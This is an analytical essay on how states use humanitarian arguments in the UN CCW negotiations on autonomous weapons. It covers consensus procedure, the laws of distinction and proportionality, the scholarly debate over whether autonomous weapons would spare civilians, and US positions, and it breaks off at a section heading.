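# Humanitarian Justifications in Negotiations on AI Weapons

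## The Geneva talks and the terms of the dispute

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether international law should set new limits on autonomous weapons. These are weapons that, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons because of the suffering they cause to soldiers or the danger they pose to civilians. Most of the governments involved want binding new rules, but a smaller number, including some of the largest military powers, do not.

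Supporters and opponents of a treaty both appeal to the protection of civilians. Supporters argue that machines will kill people whom a human soldier would have spared, while several opponents argue that more precise and more autonomous weapons will spare people whom soldiers would have killed. Governments also have other reasons for preferring one argument, above all military advantage, so a listener in Geneva has to ask both whether an argument is true and why a state is making it.

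### A framework treaty and its protocols

The CCW's formal name begins *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) and goes on to describe these weapons as ones that may be considered "excessively injurious" or indiscriminate in their effects. That description refers to two older rules of war, which prohibit indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the CCW as a framework treaty that applies these two rules to specific weapons.

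The framework contains only general provisions on scope, joining and amendment. The restrictions on weapons are in five annexed protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may add others later. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it.

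The parties therefore have unequal obligations. The CCW now has 128 parties. In July 2023, when it had 126, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counted 119 in Protocol I, on fragments, and only 97 in Protocol V, on unexploded munitions. Parties can also add protocols on weapons that nobody had built in 1980. They adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used such a laser, and many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would like it to be a sixth protocol.

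### Why one state can block an outcome

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that discusses autonomous weapons, decides by consensus. UNODA (2026) explains in *The meaning of consensus in the context of multilateral disarmament* that consensus means the absence of a formal objection, which is different from unanimity. A state that dislikes much of a text can still join the consensus and put its reservations on record. Sometimes states need only stay silent, as when the parties chose the chair of their 2025 meeting by a written silence procedure (CCW, *Final report*, 2025), in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects.

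The drawback of consensus is that any state may object, which the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes as an effective veto for every participant. No vote takes place, so a majority cannot overrule an objector. The chair has to rewrite the text until the objector accepts it or go without one, so a state that is willing to refuse can shape a draft long before states formally adopt it.

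A few states have repeatedly used the consensus rule to limit the talks. At the CCW's 2021 review conference, a majority wanted to negotiate a treaty, but the conference agreed only on a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) blames the objections of a few military powers. In 2022, most states wanted the GGE to meet for twenty days the following year, but Russia wanted ten and the group got ten, according to Acheson's *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* (2022). Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted the participation of observers, and the whole annual meeting had to run informally. Acheson and Varella write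 for Reaching Critical Will, a group that campaigns for disarmament, and their tone reflects it. But Acheson also accuses the United States and Pakistan of abusing consensus in the same way in another Geneva forum, the Conference on Disarmament.

The 1980 treaty does not contain the word "consensus". The parties wrote the consensus requirement into the GGE's mandate, and at their larger conferences it rests mostly on practice. The CCW's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), for instance, refer decisions to Article 8 of the treaty. Under that article any party may propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties (65 of 128) agree, the UN secretary-general must convene a conference, open to all states, to consider it. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots recommended this route if consensus failed.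 It is less clear whether such a conference could adopt a protocol over an objection, because Article 8 provides that it "may agree, with the full participation of all States represented", which an objector could read as requiring consensus.

A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so an objector could in principle let one pass and not join it. By blocking it, the objector also prevents the other states from adopting the rule among themselves, at least inside the CCW.

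### From expert meetings to a draft text

Before the talks began, two UN special rapporteurs on extrajudicial executions, Philip Alston in 2010 and Christof Heyns in 2013, warned about lethal robots in reports, and in 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a treaty against "fully autonomous weapons". The CCW parties then agreed, at the suggestion of Brazil and France, to convene informal meetings of experts, which ran from 2014 to 2016. At the end of 2016 they created the GGE, which began work in 2017.

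The group's mandates have slowly grown more specific. The first, which Bruun quotes in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which affirm that existing law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The parties amended the mandate that year, and the group turned to what CCW documents call the "normative and operational framework", a term that could cover a treaty, a political declaration or a restatement of existing law. The 2021 mandate was weak, but in November 2023 the parties agreed on a three-year mandate for 2024 to 2026. It asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". States that want a treaty could read "instrument" as a treaty,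 while states that do not could rely on "without prejudging its nature".

Under this mandate the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, produced successive drafts known as the rolling text. The December 2025 version opens with the caveat that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript published by the United Nations (2026). The parties considered it at their review conference in November, which ended with a pledge to develop new rules within two years but no decision on whether those rules would be binding.

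The UN General Assembly, where states can decide by vote, has worked on the subject in parallel. In December 2023 it passed resolution 78/241, asking the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In his 2024 report, he called for a treaty by 2026. Resolution 79/62 followed in December 2024 and led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Assembly resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does, but participants in New York could discuss human rights and the risks of escalation and proliferation, which the Geneva group had mostly left aside. Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees said these steps were deliberately modest because supporters of a treaty wanted to keep on board a small group of mostly Western states that accept only the CCW as a forum.

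### The groups of states

Counts of the treaty's supporters vary. Stop Killer Robots listed 130 countries in August 2026, whether or not they were CCW parties, and counted 98 during the November conference. In a Reuters report on the outcome, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Farge (2026) puts the number at around 100 and names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

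An overlapping group of states is ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. It had 42 members in September 2025, including France and Germany. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, from the campaign organisation Article 36, complained that Britain was missing. By August 2026, the group had grown to more than 70 states by Stop Killer Robots' count, 66 of them CCW parties. Those 66 are one more than the majority Article 8 requires, but a state that is ready to negotiate has not necessarily agreed to bypass the consensus rule. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an observer at the talks, has also called for binding rules, as have the UN secretary-general and the pope.

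### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

All sides agree that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons. Most of the argument concerns three of its rules. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and minimize civilian harm. The fullest treaty statement of these rules is in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which is separate from the CCW. The United States and some other states have never joined the protocol, but they accept the core of the three rules as customary law.

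An invented case shows how the rules work together. A commander wants to destroy a truck carrying a rocket launcher that has fired on a nearby town for three nights. At four in the afternoon, a surveillance drone finds the truck parked between a row of houses and a small market.

Under the rule of distinction, the launcher and its crew are lawful targets, but the houses, the market and the people in them are not. Two men are loading crates onto a cart beside the truck, and the drone operator cannot tell whether the crates hold rockets or food. Additional Protocol I requires the commander to treat the men as civilians while the doubt remains.

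The commander must next consider precautions to limit civilian harm, and the staff lay out three options. A large bomb dropped at once would destroy the launcher and probably kill about fifteen people in the market. A small guided missile fired at once would probably kill about four. The same missile fired after six, when the market closes, would put perhaps one person in the nearest house at risk. On previous evenings the truck has not moved before dark, and if waiting is feasible, the commander has to wait. The law also requires a warning to civilians where circumstances permit, but here a warning would let the crew drive away.

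Proportionality then applies to the option that remains. The commander weighs one expected civilian death against an end to the shelling of the town, and most officers would probably go ahead. There is no fixed formula for weighing civilian lives against the destruction of a launcher, however, and if four deaths were expected, two careful officers might well disagree. The test depends on what the commander could reasonably expect at the time, so the actual death toll does not settle whether the attack was lawful. If a bus pulls up beside the truck at five past six, the commander has to suspend the attack and reassess it.

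During the GGE's last session, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research ran four workshops in which, according to UNODA, delegates worked through realistic scenarios with accompanying legal questions.

### Autonomous weapons and systems that only recommend

The same launcher example shows how an autonomous weapon differs from a decision-support system. If software scans the drone's video, marks the truck as a probable launcher and proposes the small missile, but an officer decides whether to fire, the software is a decision-support system. A person still chooses the specific target and time, and can notice the bus.

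Now suppose that at four o'clock the commander sends out an armed drone to search ten square kilometres and destroy any launcher of this type that it finds before midnight. The drone is an autonomous weapon. When the commander launches it, nobody knows which truck it will strike, where, or who will be nearby. Somebody has to apply the three rules in advance, for the whole area and all eight hours, and rely on sensors and software for the rest. The commander can still reduce the risk, for instance by shortening the search, excluding built-up areas or keeping a radio link so that an operator can call the drone off. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the drafts of 2024 to 2026 refers to measures of this kind.

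The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. The definition depends on what the system does, so a weapon could meet it with or without machine learning. For decades, ships have carried guns that fire automatically at approaching missiles, and the 2012 Human Rights Watch report described them as forerunners of autonomous weapons.

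The line between autonomous weapons and systems that advise a human is less clear in practice. An officer who approves a computer's suggestions every few seconds, with no time to check them, formally makes the decision but may add very little judgement. Blanchard and Goussac stress that both kinds of system affect the human role in decisions to use force, and recommend that states consider the risks common to both. The GGE's remit nonetheless covers only lethal autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots also separates the two. It reports autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine, but classes the systems that press reports have linked to civilian harm in Gaza and Iran as military AI more broadly. A targeting program in Gaza therefore provides only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, whichever side cites it.

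### Humanitarian justification and strategic framing

A humanitarian justification is a reason for or against a weapons limit that appeals to protecting people, above all civilians, from harm in war. The CCW encourages such reasons, since its preamble recalls the principle of protecting the civilian population from the effects of hostilities. A delegate who opposed a ban because the country would lose export orders would be speaking outside the terms of the treaty.

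Strategic framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress in order to move others towards a preferred outcome. The speaker may still be sincere. A diplomat may firmly believe that autonomous weapons will save lives and mention only that reason in a speech, even though their government also wants the weapons for military reasons. The audience cannot tell from the speech alone how much weight each reason carried within the government.

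Two sentences, neither of them a quotation, show how one aim can serve opposite policies:

"States should ban autonomous weapons, because a machine that cannot reliably tell a farmer from a fighter will kill more civilians than a soldier would."

"States should not ban autonomous weapons, because a machine that neither panics nor tires will kill fewer civilians than a soldier would."

The speakers both want fewer civilian deaths and compare the machine with the same human soldier. They disagree on a factual question, whether the machine would kill fewer civilians, and the answer may well differ between a drone hunting launchers in open desert and one hunting people in a city. It also depends on how often armies would use the weapon, since one that kills fewer civilians per attack can kill more over a whole war if it makes attacks more frequent. Some objections do not depend on the number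 of deaths. Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and calls the issue ethical as well as legal. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person could fully accept the second speaker's prediction and still support the ban.

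## Theory: the case that better weapons protect civilians, and why negotiators use it

Several years before diplomats took up the subject, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, predicted that machines would spare civilians. He developed the idea in a 2009 book and a shorter article in 2010. When Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, a few American lawyers used the same idea to argue against a treaty. By 2016, speakers were making the case in CCW meetings.

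### A machine with nothing to fear

Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) begins with how soldiers behave in war, drawing on a survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq that the US Army's Surgeon General published in 2006. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking somebody or by damaging property without need, and 17% thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat people. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep the laws of war under such conditions, even after training. He thinks a robot could do better, though not perfectly.

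He gives six reasons. A robot that is unsure of its target can hold its fire, because losing a robot matters little, whereas a soldier who waits may die. It could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls. It would feel neither fear nor anger. It could combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Working beside soldiers, it could also record and report their abuses. Finally, it would avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, the human habit under stress of fitting new information to what one already expects. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, believing it was descending to attack them. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, points out that the ship's computers had correctly shown the aircraft climbing.

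Several of these advantages do not require a machine to choose its own targets. A remote drone pilot is also out of danger and can wait before firing. Better sensors can inform a human operator, the crew would have spared the airliner if it had believed its instruments, and a robot can film soldiers without being armed. Autonomy itself adds speed, the ability to keep working when the enemy jams the radio link, and the absence of anger at the moment of firing. Arkin partly answers this by noting that people have abused armed drones even with an operator directly in charge, so distance from danger evidently does not make everyone careful.

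A lack of emotion might also lead to more deaths. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that compassion restrains soldiers from killing civilians. Arkin's article repeats a claim by the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall that only 15% of the men interviewed about their Second World War engagements had fired at the enemy. Other historians have since disputed the figure, but if soldiers do hesitate to kill, replacing them with machines would remove that hesitation along with their rage. Schmitt replies that emotion also drove the massacres in Rwanda and the Balkans. Neither side measures which effect is larger.

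Arkin's 2013 paper *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* suggests that if robots could follow the law better than soldiers, armies might have a moral duty to use them. Arkin pointed out that Human Rights Watch had itself described a similar duty to use precision-guided munitions in cities, and he found its call to ban autonomous weapons contradictory. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because armies had already used guided bombs in several wars, while his laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation.

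Arkin was more cautious than many people who make his argument now. He described the research, which the US Army partly funded, as baby steps, and thought it unsuited to the counterinsurgency wars of the time. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, and wrote that he was not averse to an outright ban.

### Telling civilians from fighters

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, doubted that robots could make the distinctions Arkin's argument required. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), he argued that they could not tell combatants from non-combatants or make sure that civilian losses stayed in proportion to the military advantage.

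The law is part of the difficulty. Additional Protocol I defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces, and a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection while doing so. A camera can detect a rifle, but shepherds may carry rifles too, and a fighter may be unarmed. Machine vision has improved greatly since 2009, which weakens Sharkey's objection when the target is a tank or a ship. It is harder for software or a soldier to tell from a video feed what a man by the roadside intends.

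Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, answered that critics had confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether somebody has used a lawful weapon unlawfully. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991 were too inaccurate to hit any particular target in a city, so firing them at cities was illegal. The missile itself was lawful, because Iraq could also aim it at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or warships far from shipping lanes. A weapon designed for cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell civilians from combatants.

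For the harder cases, Schmitt sketches how software might handle the rules. It would use sensor data to estimate how likely a person is to be a lawful target. Recognising a child would lower the estimate, and seeing somebody launch a missile would raise it. Human operators would decide in advance how much doubt should stop an attack. For proportionality, officers would set a very conservative limit on the expected civilian harm from attacking, say, one enemy tank. The software could raise the limit somewhat if it found the tank among many others, since destroying it would then be worth more. Schmitt concedes that all this would be very difficult to build.

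In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman prefer cruder, fixed rules for the early systems, such as a ban on firing if the machine detects any person within a certain distance of the target. Armies could then field lawful autonomous weapons without solving the problem of proportionality.

These replies show that some autonomous weapons would be lawful, but they show much less about whether such weapons would save lives. A weapon confined to empty desert or open sea would save few civilians because few are there. The large savings that Arkin hopes for would have to come in towns, where soldiers now kill people by mistake. A weapon's legality in the desert doesn't show how it would perform in a town, and in 2013 Anderson and Waxman thought engineers were still a long way from a machine able to judge proportionality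 in places full of civilians.

### What a ban would cost

The lawyers' case against a ban rests on the duty to take precautions. Schmitt argues roughly that an attacker must choose, among the feasible weapons that would achieve the same military result, the one likely to harm the fewest civilians. The law therefore already forbids using an autonomous weapon when one under human control would do less harm. In some situations, though, the autonomous weapon might do less harm than any available alternative, perhaps because it had better sensors or carried a non-lethal weapon. Schmitt concludes that a ban would put civilians at greater risk, because in those situations the attacker could lawfully use a more harmful weapon instead.

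Schmitt says that an autonomous weapon *may* cause less harm, but then concludes that a ban *would* endanger civilians. That conclusion depends on the weapon actually causing less harm, a condition he leaves out.

The other problem is in the exceptions. On Schmitt's own account, an army may use the autonomous weapon even if it is worse for civilians, provided that the human-controlled one is less likely to succeed or would expose its operator to significant risk. The attack must still be proportionate, but the cases that the law leaves open are not only those in which civilians benefit. In some of them, the alternative to the autonomous weapon is no attack at all. In the example of the rocket launcher, suppose that enemy jamming makes every remotely controlled drone useless, so that only an autonomous one could find the truck. A ban would then spare whoever happened to be standing beside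 it. (It would also leave the launcher free to shell the town, so it is not obvious which way the total would go.)

Anderson and Waxman extend the argument from weapons to research. They write that a treaty banning development would prevent anyone from learning what benefits the technology could have brought, and that supporters of a ban "must acknowledge and bear responsibility for this risk". In *Armed Robots*, a New Republic article for general readers, they call it morally wrong not to seek such gains.

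They also respond to the objection that more precise and less risky weapons will tempt governments to fight more often. They argue that withholding protection from civilians for that reason holds those civilians hostage to put pressure on politicians. But people who expect rebound, in which more frequent attacks cancel out the reduction in civilian harm per strike, are worried about the same civilians. They are counting the harm from all attacks rather than the harm per strike.

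Critics also object more generally that the argument compares an ideal machine with a real soldier. Arkin bases his account of soldiers on a survey of exhausted troops, and his account of robots on capabilities that engineers might one day build. A fairer test would compare a machine with a human operator in the same year, on the same street and with the same sensors, and would count the machine's failures when an enemy jams or deceives it.

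Some defenders choose an even more favourable comparison. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that autonomous weapons act without rage or hatred, and that they are likely to cause far fewer casualties than the deliberate killing of civilians by Russian forces in Ukraine and by Hamas in Israel. This compares the machines of an army that tries to spare civilians with the soldiers of forces that target them. An army that means to kill civilians could program its weapons to do it, without the risk that soldiers would refuse. Replacing soldiers with robots could prevent killings that come from panic or revenge, but would be unlikely to prevent those that a commander has ordered.

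The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that it is the critics of autonomous weapons who idealise, by crediting soldiers with compassion and judgement that they seldom show in combat. Other scholars called him too optimistic about the technology, and he answered them in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Both complaints can be right, so how soldiers and machines compare has to be measured for each type of weapon and place, not inferred from general reasoning about either.

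### Who answers for a mistake

Other critics focus on responsibility rather than error rates. The philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in *Killer Robots* (2007) whom one could justly blame if an autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers could say that they had warned the army about the system's limits, and that a system able to choose for itself will sometimes choose what nobody intended. The commander did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that if nobody can be held responsible, using such a weapon is wrong. Sharkey's longer list of people who might pass the blame along includes the manufacturer, the generals and even the enemy.

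Another philosopher, Peter Asaro, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he argued that the rules of war call for human judgement, much as a trial does. On this view, a person must make the decision to kill and answer for it, and a state may not hand that authority to an automated process, however accurate. A related argument is that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity.

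Suppose the drone the commander sent out at four o'clock to hunt for launchers destroys a water tanker at nine and kills the driver. If the commander knew that the software confused tankers with launchers, or sent the drone over a crowded district without caring, Schmitt and Arkin would both hold the commander responsible, and existing law already allows that. The case is harder if everyone took reasonable care, but usually nobody goes to prison when a human pilot makes an honest and reasonable mistake either. Accountability is lost in the cases between these two, where the software does something that would be reckless in a pilot. The pilot could stand trial, but software has no mental state for a court to examine, and the people behind it may each have done their own part properly.

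Anderson and Waxman reply that criminal trials were never the main way of enforcing the laws of war. When armies comply, they do so mostly through planning, training and rules of engagement, and a state remains responsible for what its forces do. Programmers would also have to write down in code the value judgements that soldiers now make in their heads, which would make those judgements easier to inspect. Anderson and Waxman think it would be unfortunate to give up a real reduction in harm so that there is always somebody to prosecute, though they add "assuming there are any such gains".

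Neil Davison of the ICRC, in a collection that UNODA (2017) published for the GGE's first session, wrote that legal duties bind people, who cannot transfer them to a weapon. If a weapon searches a wide area for a long time without supervision, the commander who launched it may not know enough to make the judgements that the law requires. His argument would apply even to a fairly accurate weapon, and it tends to support limits on area and duration rather than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

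Sparrow later reviewed the debate between Arkin and his critics in *Robots and Respect*. He concluded that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves was weaker than critics had sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

### What the argument does in a negotiation

Political scientists' research on how groups with little power persuade states to give up weapons helps to explain why the protective argument is so useful to those groups' opponents. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe the life cycle of a norm. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a critical mass of states, roughly a third. Many others then join fairly quickly, partly out of concern for their reputation, and eventually people take the norm for granted. Campaigners start this process by framing, which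 means naming a problem and connecting it to something the audience already values. In this account, campaigners can be highly calculating in pursuing their principles.

Richard Price studied the campaign against landmines in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). He found that campaigners had attached their demand to the older rule against indiscriminate weapons, which he called grafting. They also pressed governments to explain in public why they needed mines. The campaign shifted the burden of proof from those who wanted a ban to governments that wanted to keep mines.

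Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons can also graft, by attaching their own policy to the protection of civilians. A delegate who says that autonomous weapons will save lives recasts a ban from a way to prevent harm into a cause of it, which makes its supporters answerable for deaths. Nobody can identify these victims, because they would die only if a ban were adopted. The people a ban would save cannot be identified either, but they come to mind more easily, which may be why Anderson and Waxman stress that the risk of a ban is the "less visible" one.

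The delegate has also moved the burden of proof back to where it lay before Price's campaigners began. If the weapons might save lives, supporters of a ban must show that they never will, and nobody can prove that about a future technology. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made this point in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). CNAS asked whether sensors like those that help self-driving cars avoid pedestrians could help avoid civilian casualties in war. It answered "Perhaps" and warned against closing off such opportunities in advance, though it also said that human involvement in lethal force was essential. That "perhaps" is enough to make a ban look reckless, and in a body that decides by consensus it can be enough to stop one, because states that still have doubts can withhold their agreement.

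Arguments about timing have a similar effect. In 2013 Schmitt called a ban premature because no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage. Four years later Anderson (2017), now writing alone, still asked why states felt such urgency about "merely hypothetical" weapons when they showed little appetite for a treaty on cyber-weapons, which existed and were spreading. By 2023 Deptula was writing that autonomous weapons were already a reality and that states would go on building them whatever the United States did. These writers aren't responsible for one another's views, but a diplomat who hears all three might wonder when a treaty would have been timely. Anderson and Waxman did address timing in 2013. They opposed waiting and wanted states to start work immediately on shared standards short of a treaty, before designs became hard to change.

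The argument also makes a political question look technical. Governments might ask whether they want wars in which machines choose the targets, or which countries would gain power from them. Once the discussion is about casualties, they ask instead how often the software makes mistakes and how engineers should test it. Anderson and Waxman say openly that detailed discussion of programming matters more in practice than the grand objections. States with weapons programmes have the engineers and the test results, while most other states would have to take their word. Critics who say that machines cannot tell farmers from fighters also treat the matter as technical. Unlike objections about responsibility and dignity, theirs fails if machines learn to do it.

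Finally, the protective argument makes existing law look sufficient. If the law already forbids the harmful uses, as Schmitt says, then a treaty could only ban the harmless and helpful ones. Deptula writes that appropriate rules and measures already exist, including in the Pentagon's own directive, and even argues that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because by definition they select their targets. That last argument is bad, because a weapon could select every moving vehicle on a road as a target and still be indiscriminate.

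The stronger claim concerns legal reviews. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and the United States has its own reviews. These reviews offer limited reassurance for two reasons. First, Schmitt explains that a review normally leaves out proportionality and precautions because they depend on the circumstances of each attack. Yet these are the rules that would require a weapon to spare civilians in a crowded place. Second, in a 2013 report to the UN, excerpted in the ICRC's online casebook, Christof Heyns describes the review as "internal introspection, not external inspection" that rests on good faith, and notes that states need not disclose the results. So even where the law plainly applies, outsiders may be unable to find out whether an army has complied.

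### Holding a state to its own words

A government that uses humanitarian language takes a risk, because others can quote it later. Frank Schimmelfennig called this rhetorical entrapment in *The Community Trap* (2001), a study of the European Union's eastward enlargement. Some member states had little wish to admit the new democracies, but they had praised a Europe of liberal democracies for decades and could not openly refuse without looking dishonest.

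Margarita Petrova applied the idea to weapons in *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016), which examines why Britain stopped resisting a ban on cluster munitions and gave up its own in 2008. British officials had presented themselves as concerned for civilians and defended some of their munitions as more reliable. Campaigners then confronted them with evidence to the contrary, and the government found it increasingly hard to keep the weapons while maintaining these claims. Besides the embarrassment, Petrova points to the credit Britain could win as a leader of the treaty, which is the enticement in her title.

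The same could happen with autonomous weapons. Suppose that a supporter of a treaty drew on Schmitt's work to propose a clause barring states from using an autonomous weapon if an available weapon under human control would achieve the same military result, at no significant risk to its operator, with less expected harm to civilians. On Schmitt's account, this is already the law. A state that opposes a ban because these weapons protect civilians would have trouble explaining its objection to the clause. It might say that a new treaty rule would invite outsiders to second-guess its commanders. That would be an honest reason, but it would show the other delegates that the state's objection had more to do with outside scrutiny than with civilians.

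Entrapment fails easily, though, because it works only if the government cares what the audience thinks of it and has made claims specific enough to contradict. Defenders of autonomous weapons mostly say that they "could" or "may" save lives, which no event can prove false. The consensus rule also lets a state that is willing to be embarrassed lose every argument and still block the text.

### Sincere or strategic

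One workable test of a government's sincerity is whether it would accept limits on autonomous weapons if it stopped believing that they protect civilians. If it would, the humanitarian reason helps determine its position. If it would keep its position and look for another argument, the reason is mainly strategic, even if everyone in the delegation believes it. Many cases will be mixed. As far as anyone can tell, Deptula sincerely expects autonomous weapons to reduce civilian casualties, and he once ordered the use of inert bombs in Iraq so that he could hit air defences placed near protected sites. He also thinks that America must not fall behind China and Russia. His essay gives no sign that he would change his mind about a ban if he turned out to be wrong only about civilian casualties.

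A government's statement that the weapons save lives cannot settle whether it is sincere, because a government with purely strategic motives would say the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of sincere governments and 90% of strategic ones would make the statement. A listener who began by thinking the two equally likely would become only about 51% confident that the government was sincere. Actions that an insincere government would be reluctant to take are more useful evidence. If 60% of sincere governments but only 15% of strategic ones would accept outside inspection, then accepting it would, as the only evidence, raise the listener's estimate from 50% to 80%.

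Even a whole document may not show why a government issued it. A writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva wondered whether the Pentagon had issued its directive on autonomy in weapons to calm humanitarian concern. The writer doubted this, because the directive's clearest instruction was about legal reviews, but left the question open. Lawyers, generals and diplomats in the same government may also want the same sentence for different reasons.

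Four kinds of evidence would be more telling, and they apply equally to states that want a ban.

**Consistency across forums.** A government's statements to diplomats may differ from what it tells its parliament, its generals and the foreign buyers of its weapons. A budget request for a missile need not mention civilians, so silence there proves little, but a contradiction is more serious. For instance, a government might assure diplomats in Geneva that an operator can always call the weapon off, but tell its air force that the same weapon will work deep inside enemy territory without a radio link. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell describes a view of security in which states reinterpret legal norms that get in the way of staying ahead, and contrasts it with one that treats legal principles as fixed. A government that loosens its reading of the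 law whenever a new weapon requires it would be showing that it holds the first view. A state that calls for a ban while buying the weapons for its own army would also need to explain the contradiction.

Arkin's list of unsolved problems includes software that recognises civilians and a clear way of assigning responsibility before a mission, and both need funding. Spending on target recognition is ambiguous evidence that a state wants to protect civilians, because it also helps an army hit more enemies. Spending with little military return is better evidence, such as money for investigating civilian deaths after strikes or for a safety setting that makes the weapon pass up some lawful targets.

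A state that is confident in its weapons could accept conditions that others can verify. Verification is difficult, however, because the difference between a permitted weapon and a prohibited one may lie entirely in the software, which nobody can see from outside, as the American defence analyst Paul Scharre pointed out in the same UNODA collection. An army may also have good reasons to keep its code secret from an enemy who would exploit it. Refusing one intrusive inspection is therefore weak evidence that a state doubts its weapons. Refusing every form of checking would be stronger evidence, because some forms reveal no code, such as keeping logs of each attack for later investigation or publishing summaries of test results. Anderson and Waxman themselves urged the United States to resist its habit of secrecy about such systems where it could.

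**Response to contrary evidence.** If trials showed that a weapon mistook ambulances for troop carriers, a government that valued it for protecting civilians would withdraw it or restrict it to places without ambulances, and would say so. A government with other reasons would be more likely to question the trial or change the subject to deterrence. The same test applies to supporters of a ban. If good trials showed that an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than the alternative, someone who had opposed it only because of the deaths ought to reconsider, though Asaro could consistently keep objecting. The test works best if governments say beforehand what result would change their minds, and saying only that a weapon "could" protect civilians does not commit them to anything.

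## What states resisting new limits have said in Geneva

The United States has argued most fully in the Geneva talks that autonomy in weapons can protect civilians. Its delegation made the argument in working papers and statements between 2017 and 2020, and the government repeated it to the UN secretary-general in 2024. Russia, Israel and India have made shorter versions of the argument. None of the four has wanted to start negotiating a treaty yet, and each has given reasons other than civilian safety, most often that existing law already covers the weapons.

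### The first American paper

At the GGE's first session, in November 2017, the United States submitted *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). Most of the paper concerns legal reviews and accountability, but one part describes how autonomy could help armies follow the law. Its examples include munitions that destroy themselves after use, guided bombs that are less likely than unguided ones to hit civilians by mistake, and automatic guns that shoot down incoming mortar shells, which gives a commander time to think before firing back. The United States saw a "convergence of military and humanitarian interests" in these uses, because an army that applies force more efficiently also causes less unintended destruction.

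In the same paper, the delegation wrote that "smart" weapons might allow attacks where "dumb" ones would cause "significant or excessive civilian casualties". These extra attacks could offset some of the lives that precision saves. An army with only a large bomb might have to spare a rocket launcher beside a market, but with a small missile it could attack and probably kill about four people. The delegation listed such attacks among the advantages. It added that its argument did not necessarily oblige states to use smart weapons whenever they had them.

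### The 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits

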